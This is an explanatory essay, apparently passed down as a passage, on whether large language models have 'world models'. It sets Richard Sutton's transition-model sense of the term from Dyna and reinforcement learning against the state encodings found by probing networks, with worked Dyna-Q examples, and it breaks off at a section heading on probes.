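# World models in Dyna and in language models: predicting the consequences of actions versus representing the state of the world

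## What Sutton denied, and the terms needed to judge it

In artificial intelligence, "world model" has at least two meanings. It can mean a predictor that takes the present situation and an action and returns what would happen next. The unambiguous name for this is a transition model, because it describes the step from one situation to the next. "World model" can also mean a record of the present situation, such as information inside a neural network about where each piece sits on a game board. This can be called a state encoding. According to *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from the AI company World Labs, the original definition of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn from the results of its own actions. There the phrase normally means a transition model.

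The two meanings of "world model" came into conflict in September 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel's podcast featured an interview with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no world model. Patel thought they had the best world models in AI to date. People who side with Patel often point to experiments in which researchers found the state of the world encoded inside such networks. Whether these experiments answer Sutton depends on what he was denying, and he denied several things in quick succession.

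### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far is the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the output is p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). To produce a sentence, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

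In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, engineers feed the network an enormous body of existing text, most of it written by people. At each position the network gives some probability p to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is −log p, so a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Researchers call this quantity "surprise", which makes it relevant to Sutton's claim that language models are never surprised.

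After pretraining, a network can continue any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers therefore put it through post-training, in which it learns from examples of instructions and good answers, from people's preferences between answers, and from tasks with checkable results. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, the software writer Garrin McGoldrick (2026) contrasts pretraining with this last method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In pretraining, a token becomes more likely because it appeared in the data. On a checkable task, the network writes attempts, a program scores each one, and the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely. So the description "it predicts existing text" is right for pretraining but incomplete for the finished product, and Sutton's remarks fit pretraining much better than post-training.

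Once a developer releases the network, its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. But the context, which is the text the network receives as input, grows with every message.

### The reinforcement-learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a repeated loop of interaction rather than from a body of text. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The state is the situation the agent is in, including whatever it cannot see directly. In a card game, for example, a player observes her own hand and the bets, but the state also includes the other players' cards. The agent chooses actions using its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. It learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

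Nobody tells such an agent which action was correct, and it learns what an action leads to by taking it. In pretraining, by contrast, the network gets the correct answer at every token. But that answer is only what came next in a document, and the network's guesses cannot change the document.

A chatbot in conversation has something like actions and observations. Its actions are the tokens it writes, and its observations are the tokens it receives, such as the user's reply or the output of a program it has run. "Predicting the next token" can therefore mean two different tasks, depending on whether the chatbot writes the token or receives it, and a good part of the argument between Sutton and Patel comes from switching between these two meanings.

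### The exchange

Patel opened with an argument that many researchers would accept: to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text, a network would have to build a world model. Sutton disagreed with nearly all of it. He answered that to mimic what people say is "not really to build a model of the world ...", because the people have the world model and the network copies their talk. A world model would make it possible to predict what would happen, whereas a language model can "predict what a person would say". He added that each training example gives a situation and what somebody did in it, and implies that the model should do the same. He wanted systems to learn from experience, by doing something and seeing what follows.

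Patel suggested that imitation might supply a good prior, meaning reasonable first attempts that experience could then improve. Sutton rejected this too. He said that a prior belief has to be about something, and that a language model has no fact of the matter to hold beliefs about, because nothing in its set-up ever establishes what the right thing to say was. In reinforcement learning, the reward establishes that. He then turned to what he called an even simpler case, making a model of the world, where one predicts what will happen, observes the result, and learns whether the prediction was right. He argued that language models cannot do this because they do not predict how the other person will respond to what they say.

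Patel replied that a model will tell you what it expects a user to say: "You can literally ask them." Sutton agreed that a model would answer that question well but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense. If the user then says something else, he said, the models "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". Patel's reply answers Sutton's original objection, that the models make no predictions. Sutton's new objection is that a model makes a prediction when asked, but the prediction has no consequences for the model.

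Patel next pointed to behaviour within a single context, where a model working through a mathematics problem will start on one approach, notice that it is wrong, and try another. Sutton repeated that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and will make no changes because of it. A coding agent is a better example than Patel's, because it responds to something outside itself. It runs a program that it expects to work, reads an error message, and revises its plan. Sutton's claim is false if such a change in behaviour counts, but true of ordinary use if he meant changes to the weights. A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he did put the complaint in terms of weights that never change.

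Patel then asked whether predicting the next token isn't literally predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered, "The next token is what they should say, what the actions should be." He added that it is not what the world will give them in return.

This correctly describes a chatbot writing its own turn, but not pretraining, where the network has to predict whatever comes next, whoever wrote it, including the reply to a question and the result reported after an experiment. Within a minute, Sutton himself went from treating tokens as things the network does to treating them as things it receives. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton said that it could not be one: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

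The two remarks can be reconciled in what is probably the best version of his case, though he never put it this way. The network learns from tokens during pretraining but takes no actions then, and in use it takes actions but does not learn from their results. So it does not predict the consequences of its own action and then learn from what happens at either stage.

This version leaves out post-training, which Patel raised next. He suggested that models surely had the goal of getting problems right, since they had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different. Working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, close to standard planning, because the rules are known beforehand, whereas the consequences of acting in the empirical world have to be learned. He allowed that a theorem-proving model is "in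 some way given that goal", which is a retreat from the claim that language models have no goals. His distinction is still real, because someone who knows the rules of inference already has a transition model for proofs, but nobody starts with one for customers or the weather.

Patel also argued that imitation is a sort of reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, because the network guesses a token, sees the actual one, and adjusts, much as a child tries out a word and gets it wrong. Sutton objected that the training data will never be available during the system's normal life, when no one tells an agent which action it should have taken.

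### Sutton's four-part agent

About half an hour in, Sutton described an agent whose experience is a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. In his view, intelligence is changing the actions to increase the reward, and knowledge consists of statements about the stream, which the agent can test against what comes next in it. He then listed the parts such an agent needs.

| Part | The question it answers | How the agent learns it, in Sutton's account |
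|---|---|---|
| Policy | What should I do in this situation? | From rises and falls in the value function |
| Value function | How well is it going? | By temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a forecast of long-run reward each time a later forecast differs from it |
| Perception | Where am I now? | He did not go into it |
| Transition model | If I do this, what will happen? | From having done things and seen the results, using all sensation and not only the reward |

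Sutton says perception constructs the state representation, "your sense of where you are now". He lists the transition model separately. Perception turns the history of observations and actions into a state s, and the transition model gives p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. For example, a doctor with a correct diagnosis knows the patient's state, but to choose a treatment she also has to know what each drug would do to a patient in that state. Doctors make many accurate diagnoses without knowing this.

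Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, encodes the board position. Such an encoding of the world's state in a language model belongs under perception, so Sutton could accept the finding and still deny that the network has a transition model. He would even expect any good agent to have the encoding, since a transition model needs a state to start from. But an agent that keeps its state up to date as actions occur must work out what each action did, which overlaps with what a transition model does.

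When Patel spoke of a "model" and its copies in the interview, Sutton asked him to say "network", and later explained that he wanted to keep "model" for the transition model. He made the same point in a talk on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The Chinese journalist 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that he called it an abuse of the word to apply it to a mere neural network. In the same talk he criticised companies that build world models as low-level physics simulators. He said a model should hold high-level knowledge, such as whether one will be happy after accepting a certain job. In the interview his example was a trip from California to Edmonton.

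These examples help Sutton's opponents, perhaps more than he noticed. Language can describe what will follow from taking a job or a flight, so the subject matter doesn't rule out a system that deals only in text. Sutton also described knowledge more broadly than the transition model. He said knowledge is about what will happen if you take some action, or about "which events will follow other events". The second kind involves no action, and a network that predicts the next token of a news report does something similar, though the stream it predicts comes from other people.

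Sutton had worked with transition models in this sense for decades. In Dyna, his agent design from the early 1990s, the agent learns such a model from experience and then practises on it.

### Three readings of the denial

His remarks in the interview support at least three claims of different strength.

- Reading A: there is nothing inside a language model but mimicry. It has picked up how people talk and holds no information about how things stand in the world.
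- Reading B: a language model does not predict the consequences of actions. It may hold information about the current situation, but it has no transition model.
- Reading C: whatever a language model can say about the consequences of its actions, the actual consequences never check and correct it.

Reading A rests on the broad phrase "at all" and on the remark that follows it: "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people." Patel evidently understood Sutton this way, as most listeners would. Refuting the claim in this sense requires showing that a network holds information about a situation beyond the wording of the text, and that it uses this information. The two standard tools for this are probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact, such as the colour of the disc on one square, from the network's internal activity. In an intervention,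 researchers edit that activity and check whether the output changes as the edited fact implies. One clear success would refute a claim as broad as "nothing but mimicry", at least for the network tested.

Sutton probably does not hold reading A. Three sentences after "at all", he described a world model as a predictor of what would happen. Under that definition, the broad phrase is an emphatic way of saying that mimicry yields no transition model, which is reading B.

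The quote that most plainly supports reading B is "They don't have the ability to predict what will happen." Sutton's claim that models do not anticipate a reply to their own words also supports it, as does his contrast between what they should say and what the world returns. Evidence against his denial, read this way, would be action-conditioned prediction, meaning prediction that depends correctly on which action is taken. An experimenter would hold the situation fixed, vary the action, and check whether the network's prediction changes as the real outcome does, including for actions that nobody in the training data took.

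This test can mislead because human writing often describes the consequences of actions. Ask a language model what happens if someone touches a boiling pot and it will say that they burn their skin, but Sutton can reply that a person would say the same. A correct answer to such a question cannot show whether the model predicts what would happen or what people would say. Useful tests need situations that no text describes, or ones where the popular belief is wrong. If a network still gets the outcome right, reading B fails for that kind of situation, even though the network learned from text. A transition model is a function from states and actions to outcomes, however that function was learned.

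Sutton's statement that "There's no ground truth in large language models" supports Reading C, as does everything he said about surprise. Refuting it would take a system that forms an expectation before it acts, meets a different result, and because of that result predicts better in similar cases afterwards. This is easier if improvement within the same conversation is enough, since ordinary agents that read error messages are then candidates. If the improvement has to outlast the conversation, something must store it, and for Sutton that means a change in the weights.

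A network that only mimics has no transition model, and a network without a transition model makes no predictions about its actions for the results to correct. So A implies B, and B implies C. A network whose predictions about its own actions improved as it learned from the results would therefore refute all three readings, but even a convincing encoding of the state refutes only A.

### What the replies answer

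On 4 October 2025, a week after the interview, the interviewer restated Sutton's position more precisely in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025). In this restatement, a true world model tells you "how the environment changes in response to different actions that you take", whereas language models learn what a human would say next. Patel conceded that nobody specifically trains language models to predict how their actions will affect the world.

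He replied that they are nonetheless "clearly developing a deep representation of the world", because their training rewards it, and that he uses them to learn about everything from biology to history. He argued that refusing to call this a "world model" defines the term by the process that supposedly builds one and ignores the capability. This is a fair argument against reading A but not against reading B, because predicting the outcome of a given action is also a capability, and one can test for it without asking how the system acquired it. A representation that supports good explanations of biology may or may not support good predictions of the result of an untried experiment.

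He was more persuasive about priors. He thought it was a semantic debate whether to call the pretrained network a world model or a model of humans, and that what matters is whether it helps a system start learning from ground truth. His evidence was that reinforcement learning on top of pretrained networks had produced the Olympiad results and models that write whole applications, which nobody knew how to achieve from scratch. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which began from human games and still became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero did better without them. All this is evidence against Sutton's view that a model of human talk cannot serve as a prior, but it doesn't show whether the network has a transition model. The dispute looked semantic to him because he had moved to the question he cared about, how to build more capable systems.

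He repeated the claim that imitation is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, and anticipated the objection that the "truth" in this case is only what a human was likely to say. Sutton's remark about tokens that come at you already contained a stronger objection. In reinforcement learning the choice of action affects what comes next, whereas in pretraining the next token is the same whatever the network guessed. The analogy keeps the reward but leaves out the consequences of actions, which are what reading B is about.

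Patel made two points that bear on reading C. He argued that today's models undergo a good deal of reinforcement learning on real outcomes, so it is out of date to say they have no ground truth, and that what they do within their context already resembles continual learning. The first point is correct, but his account also limits it. He estimated that learning from a reward at the end of an episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, yields about one bit of information. Animals learn far more from an episode because they also learn from everything they observe along the way. He identified this kind of learning with the transition model in OaK, Sutton's current agent design. The obvious equivalent for a language model would be to train it to predict the tokens it observes, but he had heard from researchers that the most naive way of doing so does not work very well. So by his account,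 as of October 2025, the reward corrected the policy, but little or nothing corrected predictions of what the environment would do.

Other critics took Sutton to be arguing by definition. They caricatured him as saying that language models can never do a thing because they lack some essential ingredient, and that a demonstration of a model doing it does not count. The objection holds against reading A, and against reading B wherever Sutton would dismiss a correct forecast just because it came from text. It has less force against reading C, which is a claim about what happens to a system after its forecast fails. Some also objected that the training data now includes images and video as well as human conversation, and that models learn part of their reasoning by being rewarded for right answers. This weakens the premise that they only imitate people, but it does not supply a transition model,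 because a video shows what happened without showing what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

The reply closest to reading B is that people acted, saw what happened, and wrote it down, so a network that learns to predict their writing is learning second-hand from records of actions and consequences. It could in principle extract the relation between the two. Those who argue this way usually admit that the network cannot try actions missing from the record or go back and check what it has learned, and Sutton would say that the checking is the part that matters.

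## What a world model is in Dyna

Whether a language model has a transition model depends on what counts as one, and Sutton's early work gives an exact definition. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna agents, which learn by trial and error and also practise on their learned model between real steps. The simplest Dyna algorithm fits in six lines, so we can find the line that uses the model and see what the model must provide.

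### A function of states and actions

The transition model p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each combination of next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. For any one state and action, these probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose an agent can go left or right in a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Every other step earns nothing. Going right from A leads to B, so p(B, 0 | A, right) = 1. Going left from A runs into a wall and leaves the agent in A, so p(A, 0 | A, left) = 1. The entries for room B, p(A, 0 | B, left) = 1 and p(C, 1 | B, right) = 1, complete the model.

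The action stands to the right of the bar, among the things the function takes as given. Without it the function becomes p(s′ | s), a passive prediction of what tends to follow a state. This formula connects the two:

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

The passive prediction averages over the habits of whoever is acting. Suppose a predictor learns from recordings of a walker who always goes right. It will correctly predict B after A every time in those recordings, but it doesn't take an action as input, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the walker went left. If the walker had gone left one time in five in the recordings, the predictor would give B a probability of 0.8, which depends on both the layout of the corridor and the walker's habits.

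Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, draws the same line between passive and action-conditioned models, and notes that the same record of actions and observations can be used for several kinds of prediction. A policy predicts the action from the situation, a transition model predicts the result from the situation and the action, and an inverse model works out the action from what came before and after it. Text contains examples of all three, so next-token training could in principle teach a network any of them. But Zhu uses "world model" loosely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, so a state encoding qualifies. Sutton's 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* uses a narrower definition of the model, as "a model of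 the effects of the agent's actions on the world".

A transition model can return every possible outcome with its probability (a distribution model), one outcome drawn according to those probabilities (a sample model), or the average outcome (an expectation model). For the total of a dozen dice, a distribution model lists every total from 12 to 72 with its probability, a sample model returns a single total such as 39, and an expectation model always returns 42. Sample models are often much easier to obtain, since a few lines of code can roll twelve dice and add them up, while calculating the probability of every total takes more work.

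Expectation models are compact, but they can predict a state that never occurs. If a ball is equally likely to roll to the left door or the right door, its average position is at the wall between them. Planning with such averages gives correct values in general only if a state's value is a linear function of the numbers that describe it, because then the value of the average state equals the average value of the possible states.

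Dyna can work from sampled outcomes, so a language model that wrote out one possible result of a command would be as suitable in form as the models Sutton used, provided it generated each result about as often as that result would actually occur.

### The loop, line by line

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton drew the agent as a loop with a switch that connects the policy to either the real world or a learned model. The policy sends out an action, and whichever one is connected returns a next state and a reward. The agent applies the same learning rule to results from either source, but only results from the real world update the model.

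In Dyna, a model can stand in for the world only if it can take an action and return a next state and a reward, no matter what else it contains.

The version called Dyna-Q is the easiest to follow. For every state and action it keeps a number Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. A discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, reduces the worth of a reward for each step of delay. A learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves an estimate. In its tabular form, where Q and the model are simple tables, the agent repeats these lines for as long as it runs:

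1. Observe the current state S.
2. Choose an action A. Usually this is the action with the highest Q in S, but now and then it is a random one.
3. Take A in the world, and observe the reward R and the next state S′.
4. Learn from the real step: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)].
5. Update the model: Model(S, A) ← R, S′.
6. Repeat n times: pick at random a state S seen before and an action A already tried there, look up R and S′ in Model(S, A), and apply the update of line 4.

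The bracket in line 4 compares the old estimate with a new one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best action in the next state. If the new estimate is higher, Q goes up.

The agent learns its model in line 5. The table keeps only the latest result of each action in each state, on the assumption that the result is always the same. If results vary by chance, the agent could instead count how often each one follows and treat the frequencies as probabilities, which would give it a distribution model.

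Line 6 is the planning step. It performs the same update as line 4, except that R and S′ come from the table. Without lines 5 and 6, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989 and which improves a policy without a model.

### One walk down the corridor

Suppose the corridor has α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and every Q starts at zero. The agent walks from A to B to C once. Its step from A earns nothing and leads to a room with no value yet, so Q(A, right) stays at 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0. Its step from B earns the reward, so Q(B, right) becomes 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. The walk has changed the agent's estimate for B but not for A.

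The model now has two entries: moving right from A leads to B with reward 0, and moving right from B leads to C with reward 1. The agent can replay them without moving. Dyna-Q picks its replays at random, but suppose they come in the order A, B, A.

| Step | Where the result comes from | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from A | The world | 0 | 0 |
| Right from B | The world | 0 | 0.5 |
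| Right from A | The model | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Right from B | The model | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Right from A | The model | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The first replay of A gives 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, because B, the next room, now has a value of 0.5. The replay of B gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The last replay of A gives 0.225 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45. To reach the same three numbers, a plain Q-learner would have to walk the corridor a second time and take the first step of a third walk. With more replays, the estimates approach their true values, 0.9 for A and 1 for B, even though the agent has taken only two real steps. However, the agent has no entry for going left, and replay cannot add one.

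If a network replaced the table and a probe could find in it that the agent is in A, that would supply only s. The first replay needs the prediction that going right from A leads to B with reward 0, and the fact that the agent is in A doesn't contain this. The network may also have a policy of going right whenever the agent is in A. This would take the agent down the corridor, but it doesn't specify where the step leads either.

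However, Dyna does need the encoding. Sutton's 1990 experiments assumed knowledge of the world's state, which he listed as one of their limitations. If A and B looked the same to the agent, they would share a row of the table, and the entry for going right would flip between "another room like this one, reward 0" and "the end, reward 1".

### What imagined steps are worth

Sutton tested the idea on a maze of six by nine squares, with barriers, a starting square and a goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. The agents knew none of this beforehand. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one and averaged the results over 100 runs. These agents used an earlier design, Dyna-AHC, which stores its policy separately from its estimates of value. With 100 imagined steps per real step, the agent had generally found the shortest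 route by its fourth trip.

A later version of the experiment ran Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 open squares and averaged the results over 30 runs. Every agent took about 1,700 steps to finish the first episode, because none had yet found a reward to learn from. The agent with no imagined steps then needed about 25 episodes to reach its best performance, while the agent with 5 imagined steps per real step needed about 5, and the agent with 50 needed only 3. The agent with no imagined steps was slowest even though the learning rate and exploration rate were chosen to suit it.

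As in the corridor, a one-step learner passes value back by one square per trip, so halfway through the second trip it has learned only the final move into the goal. By then, the agent with 50 imagined steps has worked out good moves for much of the maze, even though it is still wandering near the start.

Some of this gap arises because the model-free agent here is a one-step learner. Model-free methods that pass credit back over many steps at once would do much better. The planning agent also performs 51 updates per move, compared with one for the model-free agent, so it needs less experience but more computation per move. That tradeoff is worthwhile when real steps are slow or expensive, but not when they are quick and easy to collect.

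A memory of past steps can do part of the same work as a transition model. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games, had no transition model, but it saved its past steps and learned further from random samples of them. In the corridor, such a memory would produce the same numbers as Dyna-Q's table. When the world changes, however, the memory contains both the old result and the new one, and a random draw may return either. The table returns only the latest result for a given state and action.

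### When the model is wrong

The models so far have been incomplete but never false, though Sutton didn't assume this would always hold. The 1991 paper says that planning in Dyna can use "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models", and he had already run two experiments in which the maze changed after the agents had learned it.

In the blocking experiment, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short route before Sutton closed it and opened a longer one. Both Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 more steps. The Dyna-AHC agent collected almost no reward during the 2,000 steps Sutton measured after the change. It had updated its model from real steps just as the others did, so updating the model does not guarantee that the policy will adapt.

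The corridor shows why the agent's behaviour takes longer to recover than its model. Suppose that someone locks the door to C after the replays in the table above. The agent tries it, stays in B and earns nothing. Line 5 immediately changes the model's entry for going right from B to "B, reward 0". But the action's value only falls from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75) = 0.7125. Each replay of the corrected entry takes off another 5 per cent, so the value needs about fourteen updates to halve.

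When a path becomes blocked, the agent discovers the error in its model by trying the path and finding a wall. But the model can stay wrong indefinitely about a path that has opened. In the shortcut experiment, the agents learned a long route for 3,000 steps, and then Sutton opened a shorter one while leaving the long one intact. Plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its table still contained the barrier, and each round of planning reinforced the long route, which made the agent less likely to visit the new gap. The correction rule in line 5 still worked, but it applies only to steps the agent actually takes.

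Sutton's remedy was Dyna-Q+, which adds a bonus during planning for actions the agent has neglected: if the agent has not tried an action in a state for τ steps, the planning update replaces the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant. The bonus grows until the agent tries the action again. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but its extra exploration gave it a slightly lower rate of reward in the first 3,000 steps, before the shortcut opened. Sutton expected it to do worse than plain Dyna-Q in a world that never changed.

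Transition models vary in accuracy, and the definition doesn't require them to be accurate. When the shortcut opened in the maze, plain Dyna-Q still had a transition model, though it was wrong about a few squares. Likewise, even many wrong predictions from a language model don't establish that it has no transition model. But a table of random entries has the right form and is worthless, so for the name "model" to mean much, the predictions must vary with the action at least partly as the real outcomes do.

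### Trips, phone calls and other long actions

The corridor example involves a single step, while Sutton's example in the interview is a trip from California to Edmonton. The theory of options, which he developed in the late 1990s with Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, connects the two. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998) begin with a traveller who weighs the benefits of going to a distant city against the expense, then chooses between flying and driving, then between a taxi and a lift, and so on down to the muscle contractions that raise a telephone receiver. The published version, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, classes both travelling to a distant city and twitching a muscle as options.

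The transition model extends to options with one complication, which is that they take varying amounts of time. For an option ω (omega) that starts in state s and stops after τ steps, the model has a reward part and a state part:

r(s, ω) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ]

p(s′ | s, ω) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr{ω stops in s′ after k steps}

The reward part is the expected reward along the way, with later rewards counting for less. The state part gives the chance of ending up in each state, also reduced for delay, so these numbers no longer add up to one. In the corridor, the option "keep going right until the end", starting from A, has a reward part of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a state part for C of 0.9² = 0.81. Using this model once gives the agent the true value of A, 0.9, while the single-step replays had only reached 0.45.

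A model of flying to Edmonton would work the same way. Given that the agent is in California with a ticket, it would predict arrival in Edmonton and the cost of the journey. It would include nothing about the seat or the clouds. A critic therefore cannot cite Sutton to require that a transition model reproduce the world in fine detail. For a coarse question, a coarse prediction is enough, provided that it depends on the action chosen.

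In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that the field doesn't yet have the ability to learn a model and then plan with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own model of board games and Atari games and used it to search ahead, looks like one. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the company Oak Lab, narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself. Sutton wants the agent to have invented something like "fly to Edmonton" on its own, which is far more than the definition of a transition model requires.

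### Five tests

Each test below applies to any finding about a language model and is based on something that one of the six lines of Dyna-Q requires or does.

| Test | Question | In Dyna-Q | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Does it take an action as input? | Line 6 looks up a state and an action together | Defines a transition model |
| Outcome | Does it return what follows? | The lookup gives back R and S′ | Defines a transition model |
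| Alternatives | Does it answer for actions not taken? | Line 6 asks about actions other than the current one | Defines a transition model |
| Planning | Do its answers serve in choosing actions? | Line 6 changes Q, and line 2 chooses by Q | A use of the model |
| Correction | Does what happens correct it? | Line 5 overwrites the entry after a real step | Learning the model |

The outcome test raises the question of how much of the outcome a model has to return. Sutton told Patel that the model must include the reward, which he called a small but crucial part of it. The reward seems less important for judging language models. Zhu treats it as supplied by the task and leaves it out of the transition function. A network that correctly predicted an action's consequences, but not their reward, would already be able to do what Sutton said language models cannot do, which is predict what will happen.

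The alternatives test should not require correct answers about actions the agent has never tried in a given state, because Dyna-Q would fail it. Line 6 queries the model about actions the agent is not currently taking, but only ones it has already tried in that state. Dyna-Q+ also makes predictions for untried actions, but it assumes that they leave the state unchanged and earn no reward, which is usually false in an open maze.

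Experimenters still have good reason to test language models on actions whose results no text describes. But a system that fails these tests may have a transition model for the cases it has already encountered.

An agent can have a model without passing the planning test. If Dyna-Q runs with n = 0 but keeps line 5, it fills in a correct table of the corridor but never uses it, so it behaves exactly like a Q-learner without that table. Skilled behaviour does not require a model either. DQN matched or beat a professional human games tester on many Atari games without one, although it did about as well as random play on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which calls for long planning.

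Sutton insists most on the correction test, and it is also the test most clearly outside the definition. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that in Go "we know the model", since the rules specify what each move does. Programmers gave AlphaGo those rules, and it never corrected them through play. So by Sutton's own usage, a transition model need not be learned from the agent's experience or corrected by it.

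Javed argued for correction because an agent can repair a simulator it has learned, whereas one that people built improves only when people notice a fault. A simulator of Go needs no such repairs. In a shop or a hospital, where customers and treatments change, an uncorrected model becomes less accurate every year, though it is still a transition model.

The definition of a world model in Dyna specifies only its inputs and outputs. Dyna does have a distinct component that does the predicting, which Sutton drew as a separate box, and critics sometimes look for such a component inside a network, but the definition doesn't require one. The same weights that produce a network's conversation could also compute the result of an action. Since there might be no separate part to locate, researchers would have to test for this by varying the action and observing the prediction.

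Reading B of Sutton's denial is that language models do not predict the consequences of actions. Whether this is true depends on the action, outcome and alternatives tests. Reading C is that real consequences never correct the models' predictions, and whether that is true depends on the correction test.

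## Encoding the current state of the world

A researcher can test for a transition model by observing a network's behavior, but the claim that a network encodes the state of the world is about its internal activity. Most of the experiments that people cite against Sutton test for such encodings.

### A definition that leaves out actions

Researchers called these encodings "world models" for years without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition after seeing heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were disputing. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera photographs the living room, and a neural network turns the picture into commands for the motors. Let w be the real room, α(w) the picture of it, and f₁ the first part of the network, which turns the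 picture into a long list of numbers called activations. Let φ(w) be the robot's position on a floor plan, a much simplified image of the room. The network contains a world model, in their sense, if some function g reads the position off the activations:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In real networks the two sides match only approximately. Both g and φ also have to be simple. If g could be any function, g itself might compute the robot's location from activations that only copied the picture. Usually g is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the activations, and φ is something a person can describe, such as which part of the floor the robot is on.

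The definition still lets in some uninteresting cases, so they add conditions to exclude them. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. It is "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, for example, has to hold information about sentiment, so that information doesn't count as emergent. A world model is "causal" if it helps to determine what the network produces. It can also be "local", holding for only some kinds of input, and they speculate that this is the most anyone can hope for in a general-purpose system. Their illustration of a causal world model is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in it tracked the reviewer's mood, and when the researchers fixed that unit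 at a low or high value, the network wrote negative or positive reviews.

The formula does not include actions. They leave the effects of actions to future work and explain that, in reinforcement learning terms, they are defining what it means to represent states, not the results of actions on states. The vacuum cleaner's network could satisfy every condition and still contain no information about where the robot would end up if it turned left.

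A system can also have a world model by Dyna's definition without having one by the definition used for language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. By Dyna's definition it does have one, and Dyna-Q keeps its own model in a table. Whether researchers find a state encoding in a system is therefore not evidence about whether it has a transition model.

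### Map, orrery and simulator

In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas (2024) offers a looser scheme that allows for change, comparing three ways of modelling the solar system. A map can be used to answer questions about a snapshot, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets, can also be used to work out how the system changes, such as when the next eclipse will come after today's. But finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places would mean rebuilding the orrery. A simulator, a program that calculates the forces between the bodies, can handle this case because it can start from any arrangement. Each model takes more work than the last to build and to set up for a particular question.

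An orrery takes no action as input. Turning its crank always produces the same sequence of planetary positions, so it corresponds to the passive prediction p(s′ | s). A simulator can take an intervention as input, as a transition model does with the agent's own actions, but a transition model can be much more limited than a full simulator. Dyna-Q's table for the corridor gives the result of going left or right, but it can't predict what would happen if somebody moved the walls.

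Andreas placed language models "somewhere between maps and orreries" in ordinary text generation, and nearer to simulators when they have tools or can write out intermediate steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sorted the evidence similarly in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She classed encodings of where places are as maps and encodings of who is doing what in a story as orreries, and knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed simulator. Finding a good map inside a language model is enough to refute reading A, that there is nothing inside it but mimicry. Reading B, that the model does not predict the consequences of actions, could still be true even if it contained a very good orrery.

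### Probes, controls and interventions

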